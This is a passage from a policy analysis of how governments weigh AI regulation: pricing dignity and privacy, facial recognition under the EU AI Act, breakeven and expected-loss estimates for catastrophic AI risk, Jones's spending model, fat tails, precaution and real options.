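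The 2021 proposal banned manipulation only if the AI system was likely to cause psychological or physical harm. Suppose a shopping app uses hidden signals to make a customer spend €500 on things she does not want. The app has interfered with her autonomy, but the proposal would have allowed this unless it was also likely to harm her mind or body. It is hard to explain why a ban meant to protect autonomy would require harm, or why one meant to prevent harm would leave out financial loss.

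The Commission also rejected several bans that campaigners wanted, including bans on AI that predicts crime, allocates social security benefits or helps control borders. It argued that these uses could be beneficial with safeguards such as accuracy requirements and human oversight. It left the targeting of voters and consumers to other laws. These arguments are sensible, but they involve weighing benefits against risks. In practice, the Commission did this weighing first and then banned the practices that it thought had too little justification.

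The Regulatory Scrutiny Board approved the second draft and asked for further improvements only on costs, so it was apparently satisfied with the new explanation. Legislators later widened some of the limits. The final Act also bans social scoring by private companies and using only a person's profile to predict whether they will commit a crime.

### Whether dignity and money can share a scale

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that dignity has no price. He argued that something else can replace a thing that has a price, but nothing can replace what has dignity. Many philosophers now discuss this problem as one of incommensurability. Two values are incommensurable when no common scale can measure both.

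A small improvement to one option can help test whether two options are equally good or cannot be ranked. Suppose a job applicant cannot choose between an instant decision by software and a slower one by a person who listens to her. If she valued the two equally, an extra £10 for accepting the instant decision would lead her to choose it. If she still can't choose, she did not value them equally, and perhaps no scale can rank them. A sceptic can reply that she does have a ranking but is unsure what it is, just as someone may be unable to tell which of two suitcases is heavier.

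Treating a right as a limit requires a moral or legal argument that the right takes priority. Incommensurability alone doesn't establish that priority, because if privacy and safety have no common scale, nobody can calculate which one outweighs the other.

Bayefsky, in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, takes a position between pricing dignity and treating it as a limit. The 2011 US executive order described earlier mentions dignity, and she argues that agencies should include it in their analyses without monetising it. She recognises the appeal of a price, because an agency that must produce a number cannot justify an expensive rule merely by invoking an abstract idea.

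She proposes instead that agencies be specific in words. For a rule on hiring software, the agency could write that rejected applicants will learn the reason and can put their case to a person, rather than just that the rule "protects dignity". Employers could dispute that claim, and researchers could later check it. But officials would still have to judge how much it is worth spending to give applicants this chance.

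*Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis* by Rachel Bayefsky cites Posner's view that the executive order implicitly lets agencies issue a rule that fails a formal cost-benefit test if the rule advances dignity. Some commentators feared that agencies would use this freedom to issue expensive rules, and others hoped they would.

In *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, Posner and Sunstein (2017) want agencies to put a price on moral concerns where they can. They argue that people lose something when others are wronged, and that the best measure of this loss is the amount those people would pay to prevent the wrong. If 50 million people would each pay $2 to stop AI toys from manipulating children, an agency would add $100 million to the benefits of a rule against such toys. Posner and Sunstein argue that an agency that ignores such losses may be acting arbitrarily, and therefore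 illegally.

They concede that sparing onlookers this loss is not the main reason to protect moral values, and that the law forbids agencies from counting some moral commitments. The first concession matters because if the public cared little about a despised minority, people would pay little to protect it from surveillance, even though its members would need protection most. A legal limit protects them regardless of how much other people would pay.

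Economists also reply, more generally, that refusing to price a right still implies a price. A government that rejects a measure because it violates privacy gives up whatever the measure would have achieved, so it acts as if privacy were worth at least that much. This argument is easier to judge with a real case.

### Live facial recognition in public places

Police can connect cameras in a street or station to software that compares each passing face with a watchlist. The European Commission wrote in 2021 that such systems affect people's privacy, autonomy and dignity, and may discourage them from joining protests. It also thought that police might sometimes need the technology, for instance when a terrorist attack was imminent.

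The Commission considered a complete ban, which some civil society groups wanted, but rejected it because it would prevent these justified uses. It also rejected applying only the general requirements for trustworthy AI, because that would leave too much room for abuse. It preferred to ban some uses and allow others under strict conditions. In its public consultation, 28% of all respondents and 55% of the citizens who responded supported a general ban in public spaces.

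The final Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. They may use it where strictly necessary to find missing people or victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need approval in advance from a court or an independent authority.

A ban implies a price for what it protects. Suppose permanent face scanning in a city of 2 million people would prevent one death a year at no net cost. At the US value of $14.2 million for a statistical life, a city that bans the scanning acts as if privacy were worth at least $7.10 a year to each resident. If scanning would prevent ten deaths a year, the minimum rises to $71.

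A defender of limits can answer that the city never valued privacy at $7.10 or $71. The ban implies either figure, depending on how well the cameras work, and the officials who adopted it may have had no estimate of that. The implied price is therefore weak evidence of why they refused. Still, the deaths are real whatever their reasons were, and residents should know roughly how many they are accepting.

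The exceptions in the AI Act partly support the economists. If privacy had absolute priority over security, police could not scan a crowd even to stop a bombing, so legislators must have compared the two in some way. The exceptions are also hard to reconcile with the Commission's position on dignity. The Commission wrote that face scanning affects dignity, which its guidance at the time described as absolute. If affecting dignity in this way means restricting it, the Commission should have discarded every option that allowed scanning.

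But the law doesn't weigh harms by price either. Suppose scanning would recover £100 of stolen goods in each of 200,000 shoplifting cases a year, or £20 million in total, while residents value their privacy at £5 each, or £10 million in total. A cost-benefit analysis would favour scanning. The AI Act would still bar police from scanning for shoplifters, because its exception for suspects covers only serious crimes. Many small gains do not add up to a justification. This is the clearest difference between the two approaches, and here the law follows the limit approach.

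Anyone applying the limit still needs numbers. Suppose police scan 50,000 people at a stadium to find one suspect, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. It will produce about five false alerts, so most of the people it flags will be innocent even if it also finds the suspect. A judge needs such figures, but not a price for privacy, to decide whether the scan is necessary and proportionate.

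### Why a limit cannot set the level of protection

A limit works best for yes-or-no decisions about practices with little or no legitimate use, such as making intimate images of people without their consent. Most AI rules instead require safeguards, such as testing or human oversight, and a limit is little help in deciding how much to require.

Suppose a bank uses software to refuse 100,000 loans a year, and the law requires a person to review each refusal. A one-minute review may be a formality, and extending it to ten minutes might catch 300 more mistakes a year. The extra time would total 15,000 hours and cost €480,000 at the Commission's wage of €32 an hour, or €1,600 for each additional mistake caught. The right to dignity might require that the reviewer read the file and have the power to change the decision, but legislators would still have to decide whether the review should take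 five minutes or ten.

A limit can therefore set a minimum, but officials need one of the other methods to decide how far to go beyond it. Breakeven analysis works well here because legislators can ask whether avoiding a wrongful refusal is worth at least €1,600.

The EU's rights check is also better at stopping governments from doing harm than at making them prevent it. The Charter binds the EU institutions, and national governments when they implement EU law. Staff must discard an option that would itself violate rights, but they have no similar instruction for one that leaves people poorly protected from companies. For laws that promote a right, the European Commission only advised staff to choose the most protective option if two were otherwise about equal. Stricter AI rules usually cost more, so this advice seldom applies. It could not have justified choosing to regulate all AI, the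 option that scored highest on rights but cost billions more.

Treating a right purely as a limit can weaken the case for a protective rule. Suppose a light rule and a strict rule both pass the rights check, but the strict one would prevent 10,000 more unfair decisions a year. If the assessor records only that both passed, the light rule looks better because it is cheaper. She can avoid this by using the check to remove unacceptable options and then counting the remaining effects on rights when comparing the rest, as the European Commission's 2025 guidance allows.

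The AI Act leaves part of this work to organisations that use AI, through the fundamental rights impact assessments described earlier. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) warns against reducing these to a checklist. A bank could tick a box for human oversight whether the review took one minute or ten. National governments may not be much better prepared. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that only a third of member states had issued guidelines for assessing how their implementation of EU law affects human rights, and only six had guidelines that explicitly mention the Charter.

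## Assessing a small chance of catastrophe

Almost any policy on advanced AI, including doing nothing, leaves some chance of catastrophe. Officials therefore cannot rule out every option that carries this risk, as they can rule out an option when they can tell that it violates a right. They have to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk. They have an official price for the deaths but do not know how likely the catastrophe is.

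### Why the least certain number matters most

The standard method is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected loss. The table does this for four invented AI disasters in the United States, using the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death:

| Disaster | Loss | Chance per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
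| Cyberattack without deaths | $1 billion | 1 in 10 | $100 million |
| 10,000 deaths | $142 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $142 million |
| 10 million deaths | $142 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | $1.4 billion |
| 340 million deaths (everyone) | $4.8 quadrillion | 1 in 1 million | $4.8 billion |

The total is about $6.5 billion a year, and almost three quarters of it comes from the last row. The total would be about $50 billion if the probability in that row were 1 in 100,000, and $2.1 billion if it were 1 in 10 million. An assessor could study past cyberattacks to improve the estimate in the first row, but this would hardly change the total.

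Past experience is little help in estimating the last row. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the world would have a 99% chance of avoiding one for ten years. If it were 1 in 1 million, the figure would be 99.999%. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore almost equally likely in both cases. The AI models in use during those years would also have been weaker than the ones a new rule would cover.

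### How small a reduction would pay for a rule

With breakeven analysis, the assessor instead asks how far a rule must lower the probability to cover its cost. At a round $10 million per statistical life, the loss of all 340 million Americans comes to $3.4 quadrillion. A rule that costs $1 billion then breaks even if it cuts the chance of that loss by

$1 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 1 in 3.4 million

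At the current official value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, the loss is $4.8 quadrillion and the required cut in risk is only about 1 in 4.8 million. This is the ordinary use of that value, although the large numbers may make it look like a trick. The rule costs each American about $2.94, which is what the official value implies a person would pay to remove a 1 in 4.8 million risk of dying.

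By this standard, almost any rule seems worth its cost, because a $100 billion rule only needs to cut the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 48,000.

Nobody can measure changes this small. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, notes that even the overall likelihood of a catastrophe is often difficult or impossible to quantify. Estimating how much one rule changes it is harder still. Opponents of a rule can use the same arithmetic. If a rule slows careful developers and lets a careless one overtake them, it might raise the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 4.8 million, which would double the rule's cost to society. The breakeven figure is useless if no one can tell whether a rule makes catastrophe more or less likely.

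An assessor can make the claim easier to examine by breaking it into steps. Suppose a $1 billion rule requires developers to test whether their models could help someone release a pathogen that would kill 10 million Americans. The rule breaks even if it reduces the chance of such an attack by 1 in 142,000. The assessor might guess that there is a 1 in 100 chance that a group will try, a 1 in 100 chance that the attempt would succeed without the rule, and a 1 in 10 chance that the tests would lead the developer to prevent it. Multiplying these gives a reduction of 1 in 100,000, so the rule passes. If the attempt had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without the rule, the rule would fail. All three numbers are guesses, but biologists and security experts can argue about each one.

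### What people estimate, and how

Researchers have mostly estimated the overall risk by asking people for their judgement. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) collects several earlier estimates.

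| Source | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2024 | Survey of AI researchers | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and means above 10% |
| Stein-Perlman and colleagues, 2022 | Survey of machine learning researchers | Median of 5% for extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power |
| Joseph Carlsmith, 2021 | One researcher's judgement | More than 10% before 2070 |
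| Toby Ord, 2020 | One philosopher's judgement | 10% over the next century |

These figures differ in what they measure. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's potential, but people could survive one under the control of AI systems. The value of a statistical life covers only deaths, so an assessor cannot simply multiply it by the whole population and then by 5%. The figures also cover different periods. A 10% risk over a century, spread evenly, is about 1% per decade.

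The methods are also weak. Ord multiplied two judgements, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that machine learning researchers' answers to one earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded. Forecasters have also misjudged the speed of AI progress. On two of four benchmarks, the best systems in June 2022 scored outside the range that forecasters had given a 90% chance less than a year earlier. All the estimates in the table predate the AI models of 2025 and 2026.

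AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. A median of 5% means that at least half of those surveyed gave 5% or less, while a mean above 10% suggests that some gave much higher figures. A sceptic can also reject all of these estimates, since none comes from counting cases or from a model tested against events.

How an assessor combines such opinions can matter more than the opinions themselves. Suppose nine experts put the risk at 1 in 1 million and a tenth expert puts it at 10%. The median is 1 in 1 million, but the mean is about 1%, or 10,000 times higher. The mean is the right figure for calculating an expected loss if the assessor thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. Otherwise, the result depends on how much she trusts the tenth expert.

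### The case for spending more under existing methods

Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government would spend far more on preventing catastrophes if it applied its own cost-benefit methods to them. They count only the deaths of Americans in the coming decade. Others have based the case for prevention on the huge number of people who might live in the future, but Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify sacrifices that voters would never accept.

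They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. They propose a package of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, of which AI would account for at most $10 billion. They assume that the package would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit in four steps:

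1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, this saves an expected 181,500 lives.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

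The benefit exceeds the cost even with these cautious inputs. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3% more reasonable. With those inputs, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the assumption that the package would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, they ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

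With the cautious inputs, the package would break even if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 1,600, which is about 3% of the estimated risk. That seems achievable if Ord's estimates are roughly right. But if the true risk is 100 times lower, even eliminating it would not bring enough benefit to cover the package's cost, including with the more generous inputs.

The argument is stronger for pandemics than for AI. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, but there is no comparable record for AI disasters. The AI measures are cheap, though. At the cautious values, $10 billion of safety research breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade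 by about 1 in 65,000.

### Jones's estimates for AI

Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks what share of its income a society should spend on reducing the danger. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

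In his model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Risk is the probability of extinction, and the value of life is measured in years of average consumption. Jones first tries values he considers low, with an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying them implies that society should spend roughly 1.8% of GDP.

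For his main estimate, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. He supposes that spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that one year's entire GDP would buy half of that possible reduction. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or over $4 trillion a year in the United States. He also changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
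|---|---|
| Main estimate | 15.8% |
| Risk of extinction is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can eliminate at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP buys 20% of the possible reduction | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but zero in 33%.

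The zeros come from cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. As an approximation, Jones multiplies three numbers: the share of the possible risk reduction that one year's GDP would buy (0.5 under his main assumptions), the number of years (10), and the value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of GDP (0.6). Spending is worthwhile only if the product is above 1, and here it is 3. If the extinction risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3 and the best level of spending is zero. A tenfold change in the assumed risk, which is well within the range of expert disagreement, can therefore change the best policy from a programme larger than any in US peacetime history to no spending.

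The effectiveness of safety spending is at least as uncertain as the risk. No country has spent even 1% of GDP on AI safety, so Jones has no data on how much spending on that scale would reduce the risk. His average of 8.1% reflects the ranges he chose for the simulations, not how often each case occurs in reality. Still, given his results, anyone who thinks current spending is sufficient should explain whether they believe the risk is tiny or that money cannot reduce it.

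The same economics can also support accepting a large risk. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. If people value every doubling of their consumption equally, they should accept a chance of up to 33%. If each doubling is worth less to them than the last, the limit drops to 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even people in this second group should accept a risk of about 25%.

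An assessment of a rule that would delay AI should therefore count the cures the rule might delay as well as the deaths it might prevent. But Jones's figure of 25% depends on treating deaths from cancer and deaths from AI as equivalent. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore 2022) notes that human extinction is a greater harm than the sum of the lives lost, because it also prevents all future lives. A society that loses people to cancer can continue and find a cure later.

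### When the average has no upper limit

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from some catastrophes may be infinite. His result, known as the dismal theorem, concerns distributions with fat tails, where the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases.

Suppose a $1 billion disaster has a 1 in 100 chance, a $2 billion disaster 1 in 200, a $4 billion disaster 1 in 400, and so on. Each size of disaster adds $10 million to the expected loss. If there is no largest disaster, the expected loss grows without limit. Now suppose the probability falls by three quarters each time the loss doubles. The disasters then add $10 million, $5 million, $2.5 million and so on, and the expected loss never exceeds $20 million.

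In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that ignorance can produce fat tails. Someone who does not know how widely outcomes vary must allow that they may vary enormously, and limited data cannot rule this out. Weitzman argued that such tails can easily outweigh the effect of discounting. In the extreme case the expected loss is infinite, which would imply that society should give up almost anything to reduce the risk slightly.

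The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that fat tails alone are not enough for this conclusion. He traces the infinite expected loss to fat tails combined with unlimited exposure, meaning no maximum on what people can lose. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, takes his reply to mean that fat tails do not always make cost-benefit analysis break down.

If an assessor of AI rules counts only Americans alive today, the largest possible loss is $4.8 quadrillion, the figure for the whole population. In the example where the probability halves, the total then stops at $230 million after 23 sizes of disaster. That is finite, but it is more than 11 times the total in the example where the probability falls to a quarter, so the assessor still needs to know how quickly the probability falls for disasters that have never happened. If she also counts future generations, the maximum loss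 rises and the largest disasters matter even more.

### Methods that need no probability

Better arithmetic cannot supply the missing probability, so Farber looks for methods that work without one. He criticises the 2003 version of Circular A-4, now back in force, for treating deep uncertainty as an afterthought. OMB told agencies they could present several plausible scenarios, but gave them little help building the scenarios or using the results.

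One of his methods is the weighted average, described earlier, of the best and worst cases. He recommends it because officials only have to decide which best and worst outcomes are plausible enough to consider and how pessimistic to be. The method also counts the loss of a very good outcome, such as a cure that a strict AI rule would delay.

For catastrophic AI risk, the choice of worst case can make the weight officials give it almost irrelevant. Suppose a $1 billion rule achieves nothing in the best case, because AI turns out to be safe, and prevents all the deaths in the worst case. If the worst case is 100 deaths, officials must give it a weight of about 70% for the rule to pass. If it is 10 million deaths, a weight of 0.0007% is enough. Officials' main decision is therefore whether 10 million deaths are plausible enough to consider, so the method does not entirely avoid the question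 of probability.

Farber also describes robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND research institute. Analysts use computer models to test policies in hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of possible futures, instead of finding the best policy for the most likely one. They identify the conditions under which a policy fails, revise the policy and test it again.

An agency could test a duty to report training runs above a fixed amount of computing under different possible futures, varying how fast algorithms improve, how many companies train large models and how often they report falsely. If the duty kept failing when better algorithms let companies build dangerous models with less computing, the agency could add a trigger based on what a model can do and repeat the test. This would show the agency how to make the rule less fragile without having to estimate how likely each future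 is. But the agency would still need a believable model of how the rule affects danger, and it could miss a kind of failure that nobody thought to include.

Assessing a small chance of catastrophe requires good scenarios. Farber recommends that agencies share standard ones where possible, as climate scientists do, so that people can compare results across rules. If every assessment of an AI rule used the same few scenarios for misuse and loss of control, readers could see which rules helped in which scenario. At present, an agency can choose scenarios that suit its proposal.

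An agency can also set a maximum chance for a specified disaster and look for the cheapest way to stay below it. This is a familiar way to think about safety, and it resembles treating a right as a limit. However, an agency can enforce a limit of 1 in 1 million only if it can tell that risk from one of 1 in 10,000, which it cannot yet do for advanced AI.

### Catastrophe in the EU and UK assessments

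Official assessments of AI rules have used hardly any of this. In the European Commission's 2021 *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a catastrophe would count as a risk to safety, but the ratings used to choose between the options had no separate category for it. An option that slightly reduced the risk of a pandemic and one that slightly reduced the risk of faulty machinery could have received the same plus sign.

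The AI Act now addresses larger dangers through its rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes the legal definition. It covers effects that are serious and can spread widely, whether on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's examples include major accidents and disruption of critical sectors. Most of these rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026).

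*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes how legislators added foundation models to the Commission's draft. The Commission had expected suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate with the companies that built high-risk systems on them. National governments first excluded general-purpose AI, then proposed to extend some high-risk duties to it. They agreed on their position in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. Parliament went further in June 2023 by proposing duties for the models themselves. A note from the Council of the EU lists the subject among those still to be settled at the fifth round of negotiations, which led to a deal in December 2023.

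Under that deal, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The 2021 impact assessment did not evaluate the AI Act's duties for systemic risk, because they were not among its options. Under the 2016 agreement between the EU institutions, Parliament and the Council assess their own substantial amendments when they consider it appropriate and necessary. Neither appears to have published an assessment of these duties. The part of the Act most relevant to catastrophe therefore seems to have become law without an official estimate of its costs or benefits.

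During the negotiations, a nonprofit called The Future Society estimated that complying with even Parliament's strict version would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model (*EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis*, 2023). For a $100 million model, that is $70,000 to $1.34 million. At the US value of a statistical life, the duties would break even at the higher cost if they prevented about one death for every ten such models. The estimate leaves out any delay to useful products, but it suggests that compliance costs alone were a poor reason to reject the duties.

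An official assessment would have been most useful for choosing the threshold. The Future Society recommended stricter binding requirements starting at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level that legislators chose. An assessor could have estimated how many models each threshold would cover, what compliance would cost, and which dangerous capabilities models just below it might have. Legislators could have compared those estimates without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

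The UK government mentioned human extinction in its 2023 assessment but, as described earlier, left catastrophic risk out of its comparison of options. It could have added a rough breakeven calculation. Suppose the UK has 69 million people and values a statistical life at £2 million, so losing everyone would cost £138 trillion. Ignoring discounting, the preferred option would have to reduce the probability of that loss over ten years by about 1 in 390,000 to make up its £351 million shortfall. Binding rules would have to reduce it by about a further 1 in 19,000.

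Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of roughly 1% per decade may find even the larger cut plausible, since it is about 0.5% of that risk. But the estimate covers AI developed anywhere in the world, and UK rules would have had limited influence over models built in the United States or China. Ministers could have discussed whether British rules might affect foreign developers enough to matter, but the assessment contained no figure for them to start from.

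### Laws and inaction that escape assessment

In the United States, the duty to write an impact assessment falls mainly on agencies, not legislators. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Because they are laws and not agency regulations, neither needed an assessment like the one for California's privacy rules. The same is true of the frontier AI bills that members of Congress put forward in 2026. The Congressional Budget Office usually estimates what a bill would cost the federal government and whether it would impose large costs on businesses, but it does not put a value on the harm the bill would prevent. Neither the state laws nor the federal bills appear to have had a full official cost-benefit analysis.

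This has probably made it easier to pass rules against catastrophe, since nobody had to defend a probability. It also means legislators chose which companies to cover, and what those companies must report, without an official comparison of the alternatives. If Congress gives an agency the power to write detailed rules for advanced AI, the agency will normally have to assess the major rules, and the lack of a probability will become a practical problem.

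Livermore thinks the greater problem is that no one assesses a decision to do nothing. The White House reviews a rule only after an agency has proposed it, so the review can stop a wasteful rule but rarely leads an agency to write a useful one. He expects agencies to neglect catastrophic risks in particular. Responsibility for such risks is often unclear, and he wrote in 2022 that no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI. Most of the people at risk also live abroad or have not been born, so they cannot vote. People also find small probabilities hard to think about, and a yearly risk of 1 in 1 million seems negligible to them even though it adds up to about 5% over 50,000 years.

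He proposes a regular government-wide review, led by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, that would look for catastrophic risks and compare the costs and benefits of possible responses, including research funding and new laws as well as regulations. There is a small-scale precedent. Under George W. Bush, the office sent public letters urging agencies to act, including one that encouraged the Food and Drug Administration to require labels for trans fats.

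Such a review would involve the same unknown probabilities as any other assessment. But it could compare several responses to one danger, such as funding for safety research, mandatory tests and better defences against pandemics, to find which would reduce the risk most for the same money. Experts who disagree about the size of the risk might still agree on that ranking. Livermore warns that the office is already short of staff and would need more money from Congress to do this work.

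## Precaution and the value of keeping options open

Officials can still follow a decision rule when nobody can estimate the probability of a harm. They can protect people before the science is settled, or take a small step and keep the option of doing more later. The word "precaution" refers to several different rules, which can lead to opposite policies.

### Four versions of precaution

The precautionary principle described earlier is the weak form. Under it, officials can't use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay a rule, but they may still decide that the rule costs too much.

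The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. A developer would have to prove that an AI model was safe before releasing it, but no test can prove that a model will never help a criminal. Winter and Bullock (2026) object in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that every revolutionary technology carries some risk, so this rule would block advanced AI for the foreseeable future.

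Under maximin, officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is the same as Farber's weighted average with all the weight on the worst case. With a margin of safety, officials set a stricter limit than their best estimate requires. For example, if engineers expect models to become dangerous at 10²⁶ computing operations, a government could require tests starting at 10²⁵.

The table compares maximin with expected value for three policies, using invented net benefits in billions of pounds:

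| Policy | AI is safe (90%) | Serious accidents (9%) | Catastrophe (1%) | Expected value | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | 20 | −2,000 | 71.8 | −2,000 |
| Mandatory tests | 90 | 50 | −1,000 | **75.5** | −1,000 |
| Pause on stronger models | 10 | 10 | −100 | 8.9 | **−100** |

In the base case, mandatory tests have the highest expected value, but the pause is the best choice under maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.1% and the chance of safe AI 90.9%, having no new rules would have the highest expected value. If those chances were 10% and 81%, the pause would have the highest expected value. The pause is the maximin choice in all three cases because the rule ignores probabilities, which makes it useful when nobody knows them. But the pause would still be the maximin choice if the chance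 of catastrophe were one in a trillion, even though it would forgo about £80 billion in benefits.

Maximin also requires officials to know the worst outcome of each policy. If a pause let a reckless foreign developer take the lead, the pause's worst outcome might be −£2,100 billion, and officials using maximin would then choose mandatory tests.

### Where precaution is law

The EU treaties prescribe precaution for environmental policy, but in a 2000 communication the European Commission also applied it to human, animal and plant health. The Commission wanted precautionary measures to be proportionate and consistent, to take account of the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, and to change as the science develops. EU courts have since treated precaution as a general principle that covers public health, safety and the environment. The principle is therefore better suited to AI systems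 that might injure people than to those that might treat them unfairly.

UK ministers have a narrower duty. Since November 2023, they have had to give due regard to a policy statement on environmental principles, including precaution, when making policy. The duty could affect a policy on data centres' electricity use, but it does not cover biased hiring software.

An earlier UK version was broader. Carnegie UK's *Response to AI Strategy White Paper* (2023) quotes 2002 guidance from a group of government risk specialists. They advised precaution when there was "good reason to believe" that health or the environment might be harmed and when officials could not assess the risk with enough confidence. The guidance allowed a possibly harmful activity to continue "at risk" instead of being banned. Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation, wanted the government to base its AI policy on this approach.

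The United States has no general precautionary duty, but some of its laws work in a similar way. Manufacturers must show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it, and the EPA must set its main air quality limits with an adequate margin of safety.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that every state already has a duty to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They derive this duty from the right to life combined with precaution, which they consider a general principle of international law. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Even if courts accepted the duty, a government would still have to choose between a reporting rule and a pause.

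### Whether the AI Act is precautionary

Parts of the AI Act resemble the strong form of the precautionary principle, because developers of high-risk systems must show that they meet the Act's requirements before they sell a system. But they don't have to prove that the system is safe, and most can check their own compliance. These requirements don't apply to most AI systems.

The rules for general-purpose models are closer to the weak form, because legislators acted before any catastrophe occurred. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. According to Winter and Bullock, the code invokes the EU version of the precautionary principle, which includes weighing costs and benefits.

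Critics disagree about whether the law is too cautious. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the free-market think tank AEI, traces current AI rules to risk management methods derived from the precautionary principle. It argues that these methods do not suit models such as ChatGPT and that rules for specific applications would be better. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) describes how the EU and the United States both turned to risk regulation, which Kaminski considers too weak. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski objects that regulators try to improve AI systems but seldom ask whether anyone should use them at all.

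Kaminski's description fits most of the Act better. A regulator who followed the strong form would ask whether an employer needs software to rank applicants. Under the AI Act, the employer may use it if the developer has documented and tested it properly. The bans are an exception, but they cover few practices. The 2026 decision to postpone many of the high-risk rules is also hard to call precautionary, since the systems stayed on sale in the meantime.

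### When waiting is worth something

A standard net present value calculation compares adopting a rule now with never adopting it. Gibson and Tang instead recommend a flexible approach that treats a rule as an investment containing real options, meaning the value of keeping a decision open or reversible while the government learns more. For example, a government can delay a testing rule for hiring software, expand it to cover software for loans, revise the tests, or abandon the rule if the tests find nothing.

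Suppose the testing rule costs £100 million at the start. There is a 50% chance that the software is seriously biased, in which case the rule prevents £40 million of harm in the first year and £200 million later. Otherwise it prevents nothing. Ignoring discounting, adopting the rule now is worth

50% × £240 million − £100 million = £20 million

The rule passes, but waiting may be better. If the government finds out within a year whether the software is biased, it can adopt the rule only if it is needed. Waiting is then worth 50% × (£200 million − £100 million), or £50 million. The table changes one assumption at a time:

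| Situation | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The government learns the truth within a year | £20 million | **£50 million** |
| As above, but waiting makes half the later harm impossible to prevent | **£20 million** | £0 |
| As above, but repealing the rule after a year recovers £80 million of its cost | **£60 million** | £50 million |
| The government learns nothing during the year | **£20 million** | £0 |

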